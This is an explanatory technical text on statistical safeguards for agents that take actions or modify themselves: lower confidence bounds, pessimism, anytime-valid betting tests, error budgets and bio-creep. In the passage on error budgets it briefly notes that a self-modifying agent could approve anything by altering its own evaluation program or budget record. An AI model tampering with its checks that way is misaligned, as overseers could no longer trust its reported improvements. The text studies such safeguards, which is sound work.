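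The hybrid method limits how low the bound can fall. It uses a small part of the permitted error for a simultaneous bound with very high confidence, and applies the conditional calculation only to values of θ above that bound. With a 99.5% simultaneous bound for the two suppliers, the hybrid bound can't fall below −0.21.

A lower bound on the average gain from several selected options may not hold for each one. For the Seattle housing experiment, Andrews and Chen report that the hybrid method gives a lower bound of 3.8 percentile points on the average gain from moving to the recommended neighbourhoods, close to their own figure of 4.0. Yet Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024) could not place any of the area's 397 neighbourhoods in the true top third with 95% confidence, or rule any of them out of the bottom third.

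### Limiting the share of failures

An agent that carries out many actions may accept a few failed bounds if they are a small share of the total. In 2005 Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli introduced the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of failed bounds among those the agent selects. To keep it at or below α with independent estimates, the agent can use this procedure:

1. Compute ordinary bounds at error level α for all m proposals, and keep those with positive bounds. Call their number R.
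2. Recompute the bounds of these R proposals at the stricter error level α·R/m.
3. Drop any proposal whose new bound is zero or negative, and repeat the second step with the smaller R until every remaining bound is positive.

In the example with 1,000 proposals, 109 pass at first. The new error level is 0.05 × 109/1,000 = 0.0055, at which about 34 remain. The procedure settles at about 11 proposals and z = 3.27. The table compares this procedure with the other rules, using average numbers, and gives the total gain in standard errors.

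| Rule | z | Worthless proposals executed | Good proposals executed | False share | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate rule | 0 | 450 | 98 | 82% | 195 |
| Ordinary 95% bound | 1.645 | 45 | 64 | 41% | 128 |
| False coverage rate of 5% | 3.27 | 0.5 | 10 | 4.5% | 20 |
| Simultaneous 95% bounds | 3.88 | 0.05 | 3 | 1.5% | 6 |

Executing a worthless proposal does not reduce utility in this example, so a stricter rule lowers the total gain as well as the share of false executions. The estimate rule makes by far the most mistakes but also gains the most. If executing each of the 900 bad proposals lost one standard error, the estimate rule would gain only 53 in total and the ordinary 95% rule 124. The stricter rules would still gain about 20 or less. An agent should therefore control the share of false executions if each one does harm that its utility measure leaves out, such as a loss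 of trust. If the utilities are complete, the agent has no separate reason to keep that share low.

The false coverage rate is an average over the selected proposals, so the bounds can still fail more often for the most attractive ones. The procedure also needs all the proposals at once, so an agent whose proposals arrive one by one needs a different method.

### Shrinking the estimates

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the same problem the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate will on average be worth less than estimated. In their Bayesian remedy, the agent replaces each estimate with the option's expected utility given the data. This pulls the estimates towards the prior mean, and pulls noisy ones further.

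Suppose true savings among suppliers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.0, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.5. The highest of 20 estimates is then 3.37 on average. Shrinkage multiplies this by 1/(1 + 1.5²), or 0.31, to give 1.04, which is the average true saving from suppliers chosen this way. The ordinary 95% lower bound for an estimate of 3.37 is 0.90, but the true saving has a 44% chance of being lower.

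If the prior is right, the agent does not need to correct further for the number of proposals. The shrunken value is the average true saving of all suppliers with that estimate and standard error. If the suppliers are independent, this average is the same whether the estimate was the highest of 20 or the only one.

The difficulty is again choosing a prior, but a large set of proposals helps the agent estimate one. If estimated savings across many suppliers have a standard deviation of 1.80 and the sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.5, the true savings have a variance of about 1.80² − 1.5², or 1.0. This works less well when the agent has few proposals or when the one it is considering is unlike the rest.

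### A guarantee for each action taken

An outcome certificate from a predictive model has a similar weakness. Risk-Averse Calibration guarantees its certificates only on average over all patients, so they could often fail for those a hospital treats. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) require the certificate to hold with probability at least 1 − α among the cases that receive each action. For the agent that recommends films, a 95% guarantee of this kind means users would rate at most 5% of the recommended films below 3, the rating at which a recommendation has zero utility.

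The hospital can't simply sort past patients by action and calibrate the prediction sets for each group separately. The action depends on the prediction set, so changing the sets moves patients from one group to another. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by adjusting all the actions together:

1. Build the prediction sets as in Risk-Averse Calibration, but give each action its own price of coverage instead of using one price for every case.
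2. For each past case, find the lowest price of its action at which the set would contain the true label.
3. Set each action's price high enough to cover a share 1 − α of the cases that receive it. The algorithm does this by minimising a pinball loss, a function whose minimum lies at a chosen quantile.
4. Treat a new case as in Risk-Averse Calibration, by trying each possible label in turn and choosing the action with the best worst case over the labels kept.

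The guarantee holds for any predictive model if the past cases and the new one are exchangeable. Under slightly stronger conditions, Zhu and colleagues also show that coverage exceeds the target by at most K / ((n + 1)p), where K is the number of actions, n is the number of past cases, and p is the probability that the agent takes the action. With four actions and 2,000 past cases, the limit is 0.4 percentage points for an action the agent takes half the time. The limit is looser for rare actions, so their certificates may be very cautious. For an action taken 3% of the time, it is 6.7 points, which allows the sets to be so large that they never miss.

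The experiments used chest X-rays and film ratings, the same kinds of data used to test Risk-Averse Calibration, and averaged the results over 40 random runs. At α = 0.05, only the new method reached its target for every action. On the X-rays, Risk-Averse Calibration had slightly higher average certificates but made more critical errors (decisions with very bad outcomes). It also never chose quarantine, which the new method chose for 2.7% of patients. On the films, the new method's certificates were about as high as those of Risk-Averse Calibration, and it again made fewer critical errors.

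The stronger guarantee made the X-ray prediction sets only slightly larger, averaging 3.37 of the four possible diagnoses instead of 3.25. But at this confidence level, the agent could rule out less than one diagnosis per patient on average with either method.

The method can also be more cautious than the guarantee requires. Zhu and colleagues describe a choice between a safe default and a specialised action that is excellent for a few easy cases and bad for the rest. The best policy would use the specialised action on the easy cases, but an agent that uses prediction sets may choose the default for cases near the boundary. Kiyani and colleagues had proved, however, that prediction sets lose nothing when the guarantee is for all cases together. The theory also covers only a finite list of actions.

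### The case for choosing the highest lower bound

An agent that must choose one of several options can take the one with the highest lower bound instead of the one with the highest estimate. Machine learning researchers call this pessimism and use it mainly in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to make a series of decisions from a fixed record of past actions and rewards.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why choosing the option with the highest estimate can go wrong when some options have very little data. Suppose one option earns 0.5 on average and the agent has observed it 100 times. Another 20 options earn 0 on average, and the agent has tried each of them once. Every observation has a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one of the 20 has an estimate above 0.5 is 99.9%, so an agent that takes the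 highest estimate almost always chooses a worthless option. If the agent subtracts 2.8 standard errors from each estimate, the good option has a bound of about 0.22, and a worthless option needs an estimate above 3.02 to beat it. The chance that any of the 20 has one that high is less than 3%.

Pessimism also limits the loss from a wrong choice if every estimate is within its margin of error. The chosen option is then worth at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of the best option. That bound is at most two margins below the best option's true value. So if the margin for the best supplier is 0.50 per order, the firm loses at most 1.00 per order compared with choosing that supplier, however noisy the estimates for the other suppliers are.

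Jin and colleagues extend this argument to a series of decisions. Their algorithm starts with the last decision, subtracts a margin from each action's estimated value, and picks the action with the highest result. It then uses these reduced values to evaluate the previous decision, and so on back to the first. The total loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path that the best policy would follow, so the record needs to cover only that policy well. They prove that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can do much better in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and decisions.

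### Why pessimism is not always best

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) question whether results of this kind favor pessimism in particular. They study a choice among k options, where the number of observations of each is fixed in advance. They consider every rule that adds a multiple of 1/√n to each option's estimate, where n is that option's number of observations, and then takes the option with the highest total. A negative multiple gives the pessimistic rule, zero gives the neutral rule, which takes the highest estimate, and a positive multiple gives the optimistic rule, which takes the highest upper bound.

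They prove that all these rules are near minimax-optimal as long as the multiple isn't too large. Apart from a logarithmic factor, each rule's maximum regret is proportional to one over the square root of the smallest number of observations for any option, and no rule can improve on that rate. But the theorem's limit on regret can be too loose to be useful. With two options whose values lie between 0 and 1, and 100 observations of the one with less data, the limit is about 1.3, although regret can never exceed 1. Near-optimality also ignores constant factors, so the result is compatible with the earlier finding that the 95% rule has about five times the maximum regret of the estimate rule.

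The rules differ more on particular problems. The pessimistic rule does well if there is plenty of data on at least one good option, while the optimistic rule does well if there is plenty of data on every option worse than some good one, since the agent then knows which to avoid. In simulations with 100 options, Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism was best when the record contained many trials of the best or tenth-best option and few of the others, and optimism was best when it contained few trials of the top options and many of the rest.

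With only two options, each approach was best on half of the problems. As the number of options grew, pessimism became best on nearly all problems. The upper limits on regret derived for the two rules follow the same pattern. With ten options, of which a random five have plenty of data, the pessimistic rule has the lower limit with a probability of at least 99.6%. This result relies on the well-measured options being a random selection. Conditions favour optimism for a firm that has ordered for years from a few mediocre suppliers and barely tried the good ones.

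Imprecise data count against an option only if the agent has reason to think that the typical option is worse than estimated. In the earlier example, one supplier had estimated savings of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.5, and its rival had 1.8 with a standard error of 0.5. If the firm's prior is that suppliers save nothing on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the expected savings are 0.62 and 1.44, and the firm should choose the rival, which also has the higher lower bound. If the prior mean is 4.0 instead, with the same standard deviation, the expected savings are 3.38 and 2.24, and the firm should choose the supplier with the noisier estimate.

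Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best possible regret on every problem. Suppose one of two options is better by three standard errors. The neutral rule picks the wrong one 0.13% of the time. A rule that favours option A, choosing B only if it leads by at least one standard error, is wrong 0.003% of the time if A is better and 2.3% of the time if B is. A rule that favours B does the reverse, and no single rule can match each of them on the problems where it does best. As the gap between the options widens, the ratio between the error rates grows without limit, but the errors become extremely rare. The theorem therefore rules out a universally best method, but it doesn't show that any of these rules loses much utility.

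To distinguish the rules, Xiao and colleagues propose dividing regret by the difficulty of the problem. They measure difficulty by the error an agent would make in estimating the best option's value if it knew which option was best. By this criterion, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the neutral and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily many times worse. This is because those two rules can choose an option whose results were lucky or uncertain, even when the best option has plenty of data and its value is easy to estimate.

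This also explains how Jin and colleagues could reach a more favourable conclusion. Their guarantee allows only a small loss when the data cover the best policy well, but a large one when they don't. Under this criterion, then, an agent isn't penalized for missing a good option that it has hardly tried. That is reasonable if nobody could have identified the option from the data, but less reasonable if the agent knows that options with little data are often better than the ones it has measured.

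### Two kinds of pessimism

A method can be pessimistic without choosing the highest lower bound. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, give an example with two actions, x and y, and two hypotheses that the data have not excluded. With their small gap set to 0.01, the values are:

| | Value of x | Value of y |
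|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The lowest value of x is 0.49 and the lowest value of y is 0, so an agent that compares lower bounds chooses x. Its largest possible loss is 0.02, which occurs if the second hypothesis is true. Some algorithms for offline reinforcement learning instead select the hypothesis under which the best achievable value is lowest, and act optimally under it. The best achievable value is 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.51 under the second, so such an algorithm selects the second and chooses y. It loses 1 if the first hypothesis is true.

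Designers have a practical reason to use this method, since their models often represent only the value of acting optimally under each hypothesis, which isn't enough to evaluate an arbitrary policy under all of them. Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses more robustly from the same information. The example shows the danger of being pessimistic about the world before comparing the actions. It isn't an argument against choosing the action with the highest lower bound, because that rule gives the right answer here.

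### Routing queries to language models

Andrews and Chen apply these methods to a firm that must choose a language model to answer its queries. Their data come from Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models by which of two answers users prefer. On 24 August 2026 it listed 394 models, 218 of them non-proprietary. Each model has an estimated score and a standard error. Andrews and Chen treat the errors in the scores as independent because they lack the data to measure how those errors are related.

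If the firm cares only about the score, every method tested recommends the model with the highest estimate, which is Claude Fable among all models and Kimi K3 among the non-proprietary ones. The 95% lower bounds from different methods differ by at most 4 points. The conditional and hybrid methods give the highest bounds for Claude Fable, which is a clear winner. They seem to do less well for Kimi K3, as expected, because they are sensitive to the runner-up and GLM 5.3 is a close competitor. The firm could also spread its queries over several models to reduce the uncertainty, but a bound that allows for every possible mixture of 394 models is about 10 points lower.

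The choice becomes harder when price matters. Andrews and Chen use models' market shares on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, to estimate that customers will pay $9.24 per million tokens for 100 extra points (95% interval: $5.63 to $14.53). At that rate, each dollar per million tokens takes about 11 points off a model's score. After this adjustment, GLM 5.3 has the highest estimated score among non-proprietary models, but Mimo 2.5 is close behind and has a much smaller standard error. The max-t method gives Mimo 2.5 the higher lower bound and so selects it. The method's guarantee for Mimo 2.5 is also stronger than the one any of the other methods can give for GLM 5.3.

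The reason is the same as in the earlier example of two suppliers. With simultaneous bounds, in every sample, recommending the model with the highest lower bound gives a guarantee at least as strong as recommending the model with the highest estimate.

However, the recommendation depends on the size of the penalty for price. Every method recommends GLM 5.3 if the penalty is halved and Mimo 2.5 if it is doubled. The certificates also do not account for the uncertainty in the estimated penalty, whose interval is wide. When Andrews and Chen certify regret instead of utility at the estimated penalty, the recommendation returns to GLM 5.3, with a 95% guarantee that the firm gives up no more than 22.5 points. The better-measured model is therefore the right choice for a firm that wants the highest guaranteed quality for its money, but not necessarily for one that is equally concerned about missing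 a better model.

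## How does the rule behave over a long run of decisions?

When a firm picks one language model from a list, it sees all the candidates at once and can correct for their number. An agent that works for years gets its proposals one after another, and its guarantee can fail in three other ways. Preventing one of these failures doesn't prevent the others. The agent may keep collecting data on a single proposal until the bound turns positive. It may decide on so many proposals that some worthless ones pass by luck. It may use past results to design new proposals, or test them on data it has already used.

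### Looking until the bound turns positive

Suppose the ordering agent computes a new 95% bound after every batch of trial orders and switches as soon as the bound is positive. If the new supplier saves nothing, each check is another chance for the agent to switch because of a lucky run. With two checks, one halfway through the data and one at the end, the agent switches 8% of the time instead of 5%.

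In a 1969 article, Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how repeated looks at the data raise the error rate of two-sided tests at the 5% level. The rate is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten, 25% with twenty and 37% with a hundred. With unlimited looks it reaches 100%. Even when the true saving is zero, the estimate divided by its standard error will eventually exceed any fixed number, so an agent that keeps testing such a supplier indefinitely will at some point switch to it.

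The agent can avoid the problem by fixing the number of orders in advance and checking the bound only once, after the last order. But it then has to complete the trial even if the supplier is obviously good or bad after a few orders.

### A test that allows any number of looks

The alternative is a test that remains valid however often the agent checks the data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses such a test, which treats the data as a series of bets, for programs that modify themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine (2003) is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after formally proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with statistical evidence.

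Let each observation X be the difference in score between the new version and the old one on some task, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The agent starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of its current wealth on each observation being positive. After n observations its wealth is

W = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λXₙ).

With λ between 0 and 1, the wealth can't be negative. If the change is not an improvement, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, whatever has happened so far, so the wealth does not rise on average. The agent accepts the change if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

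To see why this limits the error to α, suppose the agent stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 1/α. No stopping rule can make unfavourable bets favourable, so the agent's average wealth is still at most 1. If its wealth reaches 1/α with probability p, its average wealth is at least p/α, so p is at most α. Jean Ville published this result, known as Ville's inequality, in 1939. It also makes the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues valid at every step.

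The stake affects how soon the agent can detect an improvement. Suppose each observation is either +1 or −1 and the agent stakes 0.2, so each observation multiplies its wealth by 1.2 or 0.8. If the average gain is 0.25, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 100 observations. If the average gain is 0.10, the stake is too large, and losses outweigh gains in the long run even though each bet is favourable. The agent will then accept the change only after an early lucky run. A stake of 0.10 would work, but it would take about 600 observations. The agent doesn't know the gain beforehand, so it can divide its initial wealth among several stakes and use the total, but it can't report only the stake that turned out best.

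An agent that wants a number instead of a yes or no can bet against every possible value of θ in the same way. Its lower bound is the smallest value that it has not yet rejected. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses a related bound for which there is a formula. For normal data with a known standard deviation, one version subtracts

s·√((1 + c/n)(2 ln(1/α) + ln(1 + n/c)))

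from the estimate after n observations, where c is a constant that the agent chooses in advance to make the bound tightest near some sample size.

Savings on individual orders had a standard deviation of about 4.7 dollars in the supplier example. If the estimate stays at 2.0, the ordinary 95% bound becomes positive at 16 orders, and the anytime-valid bound with c = 6 becomes positive at 52. An agent that wants to be free to check the bound at any time therefore needs about three times as much data here, though it can make up some of the difference by stopping early when a supplier is much better than expected.

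### One error budget for many decisions

An anytime-valid bound limits the risk of false execution for a single proposal, but an agent that evaluates many proposals becomes more likely to have a worthless one pass by luck, as with the 20 worthless suppliers. If 40 independent worthless proposals each have exactly a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one false execution is 87%.

To limit the probability of ever making a false execution, the agent can set a total error budget δ and divide it among successive attempts. Wu and colleagues give the k-th attempt the level

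α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

The chance of at least one false execution is at most the sum of the separate levels, as with simultaneous bounds for a batch. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the levels for the first K attempts sum to δ(1 − 1/(K + 1)). This never exceeds δ, however large K is, so the agent doesn't have to know in advance how many proposals it will receive.

This argument (a union bound) does not require the attempts to be independent, so the agent may use earlier results to design later proposals. But each test must be valid given everything the agent knew when the test began. Normally this means the agent fixes the proposal and its error level before collecting fresh data.

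The levels fall quickly. The table shows the requirements suppliers must meet at δ = 0.05 when each is looked at once and measured with a standard error of 1.5 dollars.

| Attempt | Error level | z | Estimated saving needed | Chance of passing if the true saving is 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 1.96 | 2.94 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 2.39 | 3.59 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 3.32 | 4.98 | 26% |
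| 40 | 0.00003 | 4.01 | 6.01 | 9% |

Under the ordinary 95% rule, such a supplier passes 85% of the time at every attempt. An agent that knows it will make exactly 40 attempts can give each one δ/40 instead, and the supplier then passes 36% of the time whenever it arrives. Sengupta uses a schedule that falls more slowly over long runs, and warns that the plausible formula δ/[2k·ln²(k + 1)] adds up to 1.69δ, which exceeds the agent's budget of δ.

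Wu and colleagues also require the agent to reserve each error level before it sees the data, count failed and interrupted attempts, and never start again from k = 1 after a restart. The agent must not change the program that evaluates proposals or the record of the budget, since it could then approve anything. Preliminary screening on other data uses none of the budget, so the agent can drop unpromising proposals before opening a formal test.

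If all this holds and the measure of utility stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change is an improvement and utility never falls. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, add that the agent can sum the lower bounds on the gains from its accepted changes to get a lower bound on the total improvement. If three changes have lower bounds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, the total improvement is at least 0.06 with the same probability.

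### Limiting the share of mistakes instead

An agent that expects to make thousands of changes may tolerate a few mistakes. Online false-discovery control limits the expected share of executed actions that are false executions. It works when proposals arrive one by one, unlike the false-coverage procedure, which is for a single batch.

In "alpha-investing", which Dean Foster and Robert Stine published in 2008, the agent has an allowance for error that it spends on tests and replenishes whenever a proposal passes. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, adapt this method to updates of medical software. In a simple version, the agent chooses each error level so that the sum of all levels so far is at most

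α × (1 + number of actions already executed).

The expected number of false executions is at most the expected sum of the error levels, and therefore at most α times the expected value of one plus the number of executions. With α = 0.05, the levels may total 1.0 once an agent has executed 19 actions, which is 20 times the total allowed under a lifetime limit of 0.05.

The agent can keep testing at useful levels as long as it keeps finding improvements. But this comes with a weaker guarantee, which allows about five mistakes in 100 executions. Harmless and disastrous mistakes count equally, so the guarantee suits changes that do little damage and are easy to reverse.

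Feng and colleagues note that a developer could also exploit the formula by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable as replacements for the other. Every approval would add to the allowance even though the product never improved. Their method therefore replenishes the allowance only when a version proves better than the last one that earned a replenishment.

### Testing new proposals on old data

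An error budget may be useless if the agent designs proposals with the same data it uses to test them. Suppose an agent wants to improve a program that answers yes-or-no questions, and the correct answers are coin tosses, so no program can do better than 50% on new questions. The agent generates 100 random answering rules and learns only whether each scores above or below half on a test of 1,000 questions. It reverses the rules that score below half, then answers every question by majority vote of the 100 rules.

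The vote gets about 60% of the test questions right, and its ordinary 95% lower bound is about 57%. Correcting for 101 proposals with Hoeffding's inequality widens the margin to 6 points, which lowers the bound only to 54%. This correction fails because the vote, which is the final proposal, depends on the data. The 100 yes-or-no results behind it could have led to any of 2¹⁰⁰ different votes, and a valid correction must cover them all. Doing so widens the margin to 19 points and lowers the bound to 41%.

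The safest remedy is to test every proposal on new data. When new data are scarce, the agent can limit what it learns from the old. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *The reusable holdout*, a 2015 article. The agent develops its proposals on training data, while a separate program guards the test data (the holdout). For each proposal, the program works as follows:

1. Compute the proposal's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
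2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, report only the training score.
3. Otherwise, report the holdout score with some noise added, and deduct one from a limited allowance of such answers.

In the coin-toss example, each random rule scores about the same on both sets, so the agent learns almost nothing about the holdout. The majority vote would score 60% on the training data and 50% on the holdout, and the program would reveal the difference. The agent can ask a very large number of questions, but it needs a new holdout once a limited number of them have exposed a discrepancy. The answers are accurate only to within a tolerance, which the agent must subtract to get a lower bound. Feng and colleagues note that methods that reuse test data can't evaluate an update that relies on a measurement nobody took when the data were collected.

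Wu and colleagues instead draw a new random sample from the same fixed pool for every attempt. This is valid even if the agent has seen the items before, but the conclusion applies only to the pool. In the coin-toss example, a new sample would correctly show that the vote gets 60% of those 1,000 questions right, but that result wouldn't help predict its accuracy on any other questions.

One test of this method used an image-recognition program, with a pool of 49,968 images and 25,000 random draws per attempt. The first proposed change to the program's training improved accuracy by 11.7 percentage points on the development images and 11.9 points on the confirmation sample, so it was adopted. A second change, built on the first, gained 0.4 points on the development images but lost 0.02 points on the confirmation sample, so it was rejected. On 12,804 separate images, the first change raised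 accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the second would have added only 0.04 points. Two attempts can show that the procedure works in practice but are too few to measure its error rate.

Many self-improving systems have no comparable protection. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) surveys methods that search for better versions of an agent and notes that revisions selected for their measured performance can overfit or lose earlier abilities.

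### What an error budget achieved in simulations

The September 2026 version of Wu and colleagues' paper includes two sets of simulations in which the true utility of every change is known. In the first, a program approximates the integrals of 36 functions and can change how finely it divides the interval. Utility is the share of integrals it approximates to within a tolerance. Each of the 2,000 runs has 40 rounds, and the program tries each proposed change on eight randomly drawn functions. The table shows the results for the looser of two tolerances.

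| Policy | Runs with a false execution | Final utility | Evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt whatever passes the first trial | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirm each change at α = 0.05 | None | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirm with a total budget of 0.05 | None | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The budgeted policy prevented the errors but used 8.9 times as many evaluations. Ordinary confirmation at 5% did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations, so the benefit came from confirming the changes rather than from the budget. At the stricter tolerance, no policy made an error and all reached the same utility, so the extra evaluations had no benefit.

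The second set used artificial proposals. In the simplest settings, 25% of them had a large gain (0.25 or 0.10, depending on the setting), 20% had a gain of 0.05, 30% had no effect and 25% did harm. With a budget, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs included a false execution, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when the agent tested each change at 5%. Final utility was also lower with the budget in all four settings. The difference was small when the large gain was 0.25 (1.25 instead of 1.30), but larger when it was 0.10 (0.03 instead of 0.12).

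The mistakes that the budget prevented would have done almost no damage, because nearly all of them were changes with no effect. In the less favourable setting, the agent gave up about three quarters of its possible improvement to avoid them. A budget is much easier to justify when a false execution is likely to be harmful or when each change uses up resources.

The error rate without a budget was also far below the 87% for 40 worthless proposals. Only about 12 of the 40 proposals in a run had no effect, and about four of those passed the first trial. The betting test then accepted each of these with a probability of about 1%, below its upper limit of 5%, because the agent checked its wealth only three times. To judge how much it needs a budget, an agent should therefore estimate how many worthless proposals reach its tests and how often they pass.

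Wu and colleagues also calculated the chance of accepting a real gain of 0.10 with at most 512 observations. It was 28.7% at α = 0.05 but only 4.6% at the level for the tenth attempt, 0.05/110. These chances were low partly because of the limit on observations and partly because the agent staked 0.2 on each bet, which is too much for a gain of 0.10. The best possible test with the same data would have accepted the change 73.3% of the time at α = 0.05 and 14.6% at the tenth attempt's level, so a better test would have helped but could not have made up for the lower level.

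### When a fixed budget ends improvement

As the error levels fall, an agent that never regains any of its budget may eventually be unable to accept any proposal. Feng and colleagues call this "alpha-death". Whether it happens depends on how much evidence the agent can collect for each proposal.

Suppose each attempt can use at most N new observations, each +1 or −1. Wu and colleagues point out that no sequence of N results is more than 2ᴺ times as probable under an improvement as under no effect. If a test accepts a change with no effect with probability at most α_k, it therefore accepts a real improvement with probability at most 2ᴺ·α_k. Since the α_k sum to at most δ, the expected number of acceptances over all attempts is at most 2ᴺ·δ. The agent will therefore accept only finitely many changes, even if an unlimited number of good ones arrive. This limit is too large to give a useful estimate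 of when improvement will stop, since for N = 512 and δ = 0.05 it has more than 150 digits.

The argument fails if the agent can collect more data for later attempts, and the necessary increase is modest. Using Hoeffding's inequality, Wu and colleagues derive a sample size that is sufficient to detect a gain μ with probability 1 − β:

n = (2/μ²)·(√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))².

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.10, the agent needs about 2,000 observations at the first attempt, 3,300 at the tenth, 4,500 at the hundredth and 5,800 at the thousandth. An agent whose proposals remain equally good can therefore continue indefinitely if it slowly makes its tests larger.

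Shrinking gains are a more serious obstacle, because halving the gain quadruples the sample size. Cai and colleagues study this problem for agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. A change that repairs failures can harm tasks that the agent used to complete. Their condition for adopting a change uses the inequality

total gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)·d,

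where Z is the agent's failure rate, L is the change's contribution from tasks the agent tends to fail, and d is the average size of the change in performance on tasks it tends to complete. If the agent fails 20% of the time, a contribution of 0.06 and a d of 0.05 guarantee a gain of at least 0.06 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02.

Cai and colleagues' simplest rule sets a maximum for d and counts the whole amount as a possible loss. Suppose the agent already succeeds 95% of the time and the maximum is 0.05. A change that repaired every failure could add only 0.05, and the rule subtracts 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for possible losses. The remaining 0.0025 is less than any realistic allowance for measurement error, so the agent can't adopt even a perfect change. A second rule avoids this limit by measuring how much each change actually harms the tasks the agent used to complete. But the agent still has to tell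 ever smaller gains from losses. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of evaluations must grow at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the remaining distance from perfect performance. In an example they construct, the second rule can confirm an improvement if the number of tasks and the number of runs per task each grow roughly as 1/u², so the total number of runs grows much faster than that minimum.

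Cai and colleagues tested how often validation blocks good changes with DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. A language model produced 288 modifications to a problem-solving program, and the rule approved two after testing on 48 problems. On separate problems, about a third of the modifications appeared to meet the target, though the estimates were very uncertain. The researchers then tested three promising candidates further and confirmed that one of the rejected modifications improved the success rate on those problems by at least 5.6 percentage points. In its original test, the estimated contribution from failed tasks was 0.146, far above the required 0.05, but the lower bound was only 0.038. An agent in normal use would probably never have discovered the mistake, because it wouldn't have kept testing a change it had rejected.

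An agent can also renew its error budget. Feng and colleagues let the budget return after a fixed number of rounds, 15 in their simulations. The limit on mistakes then applies to any period of that length but not to the agent's whole lifetime. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every few years, with automatic approval in between.

### Small losses that add up

Feng and colleagues were mainly concerned with another long-run problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep. Regulators often approve a new version of a product if it is "non-inferior", meaning worse by no more than a small margin. If every version only has to be non-inferior to the one before, a series of approvals can make the product much worse.

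One simulation followed updates to a diagnostic program whose accuracy was measured by sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the program detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and reduced the other by no more than 5 percentage points. The program's developer alternated between updates that lost 2.5 points of sensitivity and gained 1.25 points of specificity, and updates that did the reverse. Each update was acceptable by itself, but every pair reduced both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that tested each update against the current version at the 5% significance level approved about nine updates over 200 rounds, and both measures fell from about 79% to 72%.

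Comparing every update with the original version prevents a fall far below the starting point, but later improvements can still be lost. In a simulation where the proposals improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, this policy approved about 42 updates and ended with both measures at 75%. A policy that compared each update with all previously approved versions approved only two and ended at 80%.

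Feng and colleagues use the full error level for each of the extra comparisons by testing an update against the oldest approved version first and continuing to the next only if it passes. This works because a false approval requires an error in the first comparison where the update is truly unacceptable. The policy is slower when every proposal is good. In a simulation with gains of 4 points per update, average accuracy over the run was about 75%, compared with 77% for the policy that compared updates only with the current version and 79% for approving everything.

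The lower-bound rule with a cut-off of zero avoids bio-creep in a single measure of utility, since each change that passes is an improvement unless its bound fails. Bio-creep is a risk again if the agent uses a negative cut-off to accept roughly neutral changes. If it tolerates a loss of 0.01 per change, 20 accepted changes can lower its utility by 0.20 without any bound failing. Such an agent should also compare each change with its best earlier version.

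All these comparisons assume that the relative merits of two versions stay the same. When Feng and colleagues made them vary over time, their controlled policy ended the run with 63% accuracy, compared with 77% for keeping the original version throughout. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier methods control errors only if the data come independently from the same distribution throughout. An error budget can't correct for a change in the population, because every test may then be valid for patients whom the program no longer sees.

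### Changes that alter the data

Sometimes the agent itself causes the shift. A supplier that handled ten trial orders well may deliver late once it receives all the firm's orders. The trial data were accurate, but the firm collected them under conditions that no longer hold after it switches suppliers.

Sengupta tries to allow for this in a system that edits its own harness. The system runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, computes an anytime-valid lower bound on the difference in reward, and subtracts a correction:

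corrected bound = lower bound on the gain − ε·D.

D measures how far apart the two distributions of rewards are, and ε is the assumed strength of a change's effect on future data. For example, if every reward rises by 0.10, D is 0.10. With a lower bound of 0.04 and ε = 0.3, the corrected bound is 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.01.

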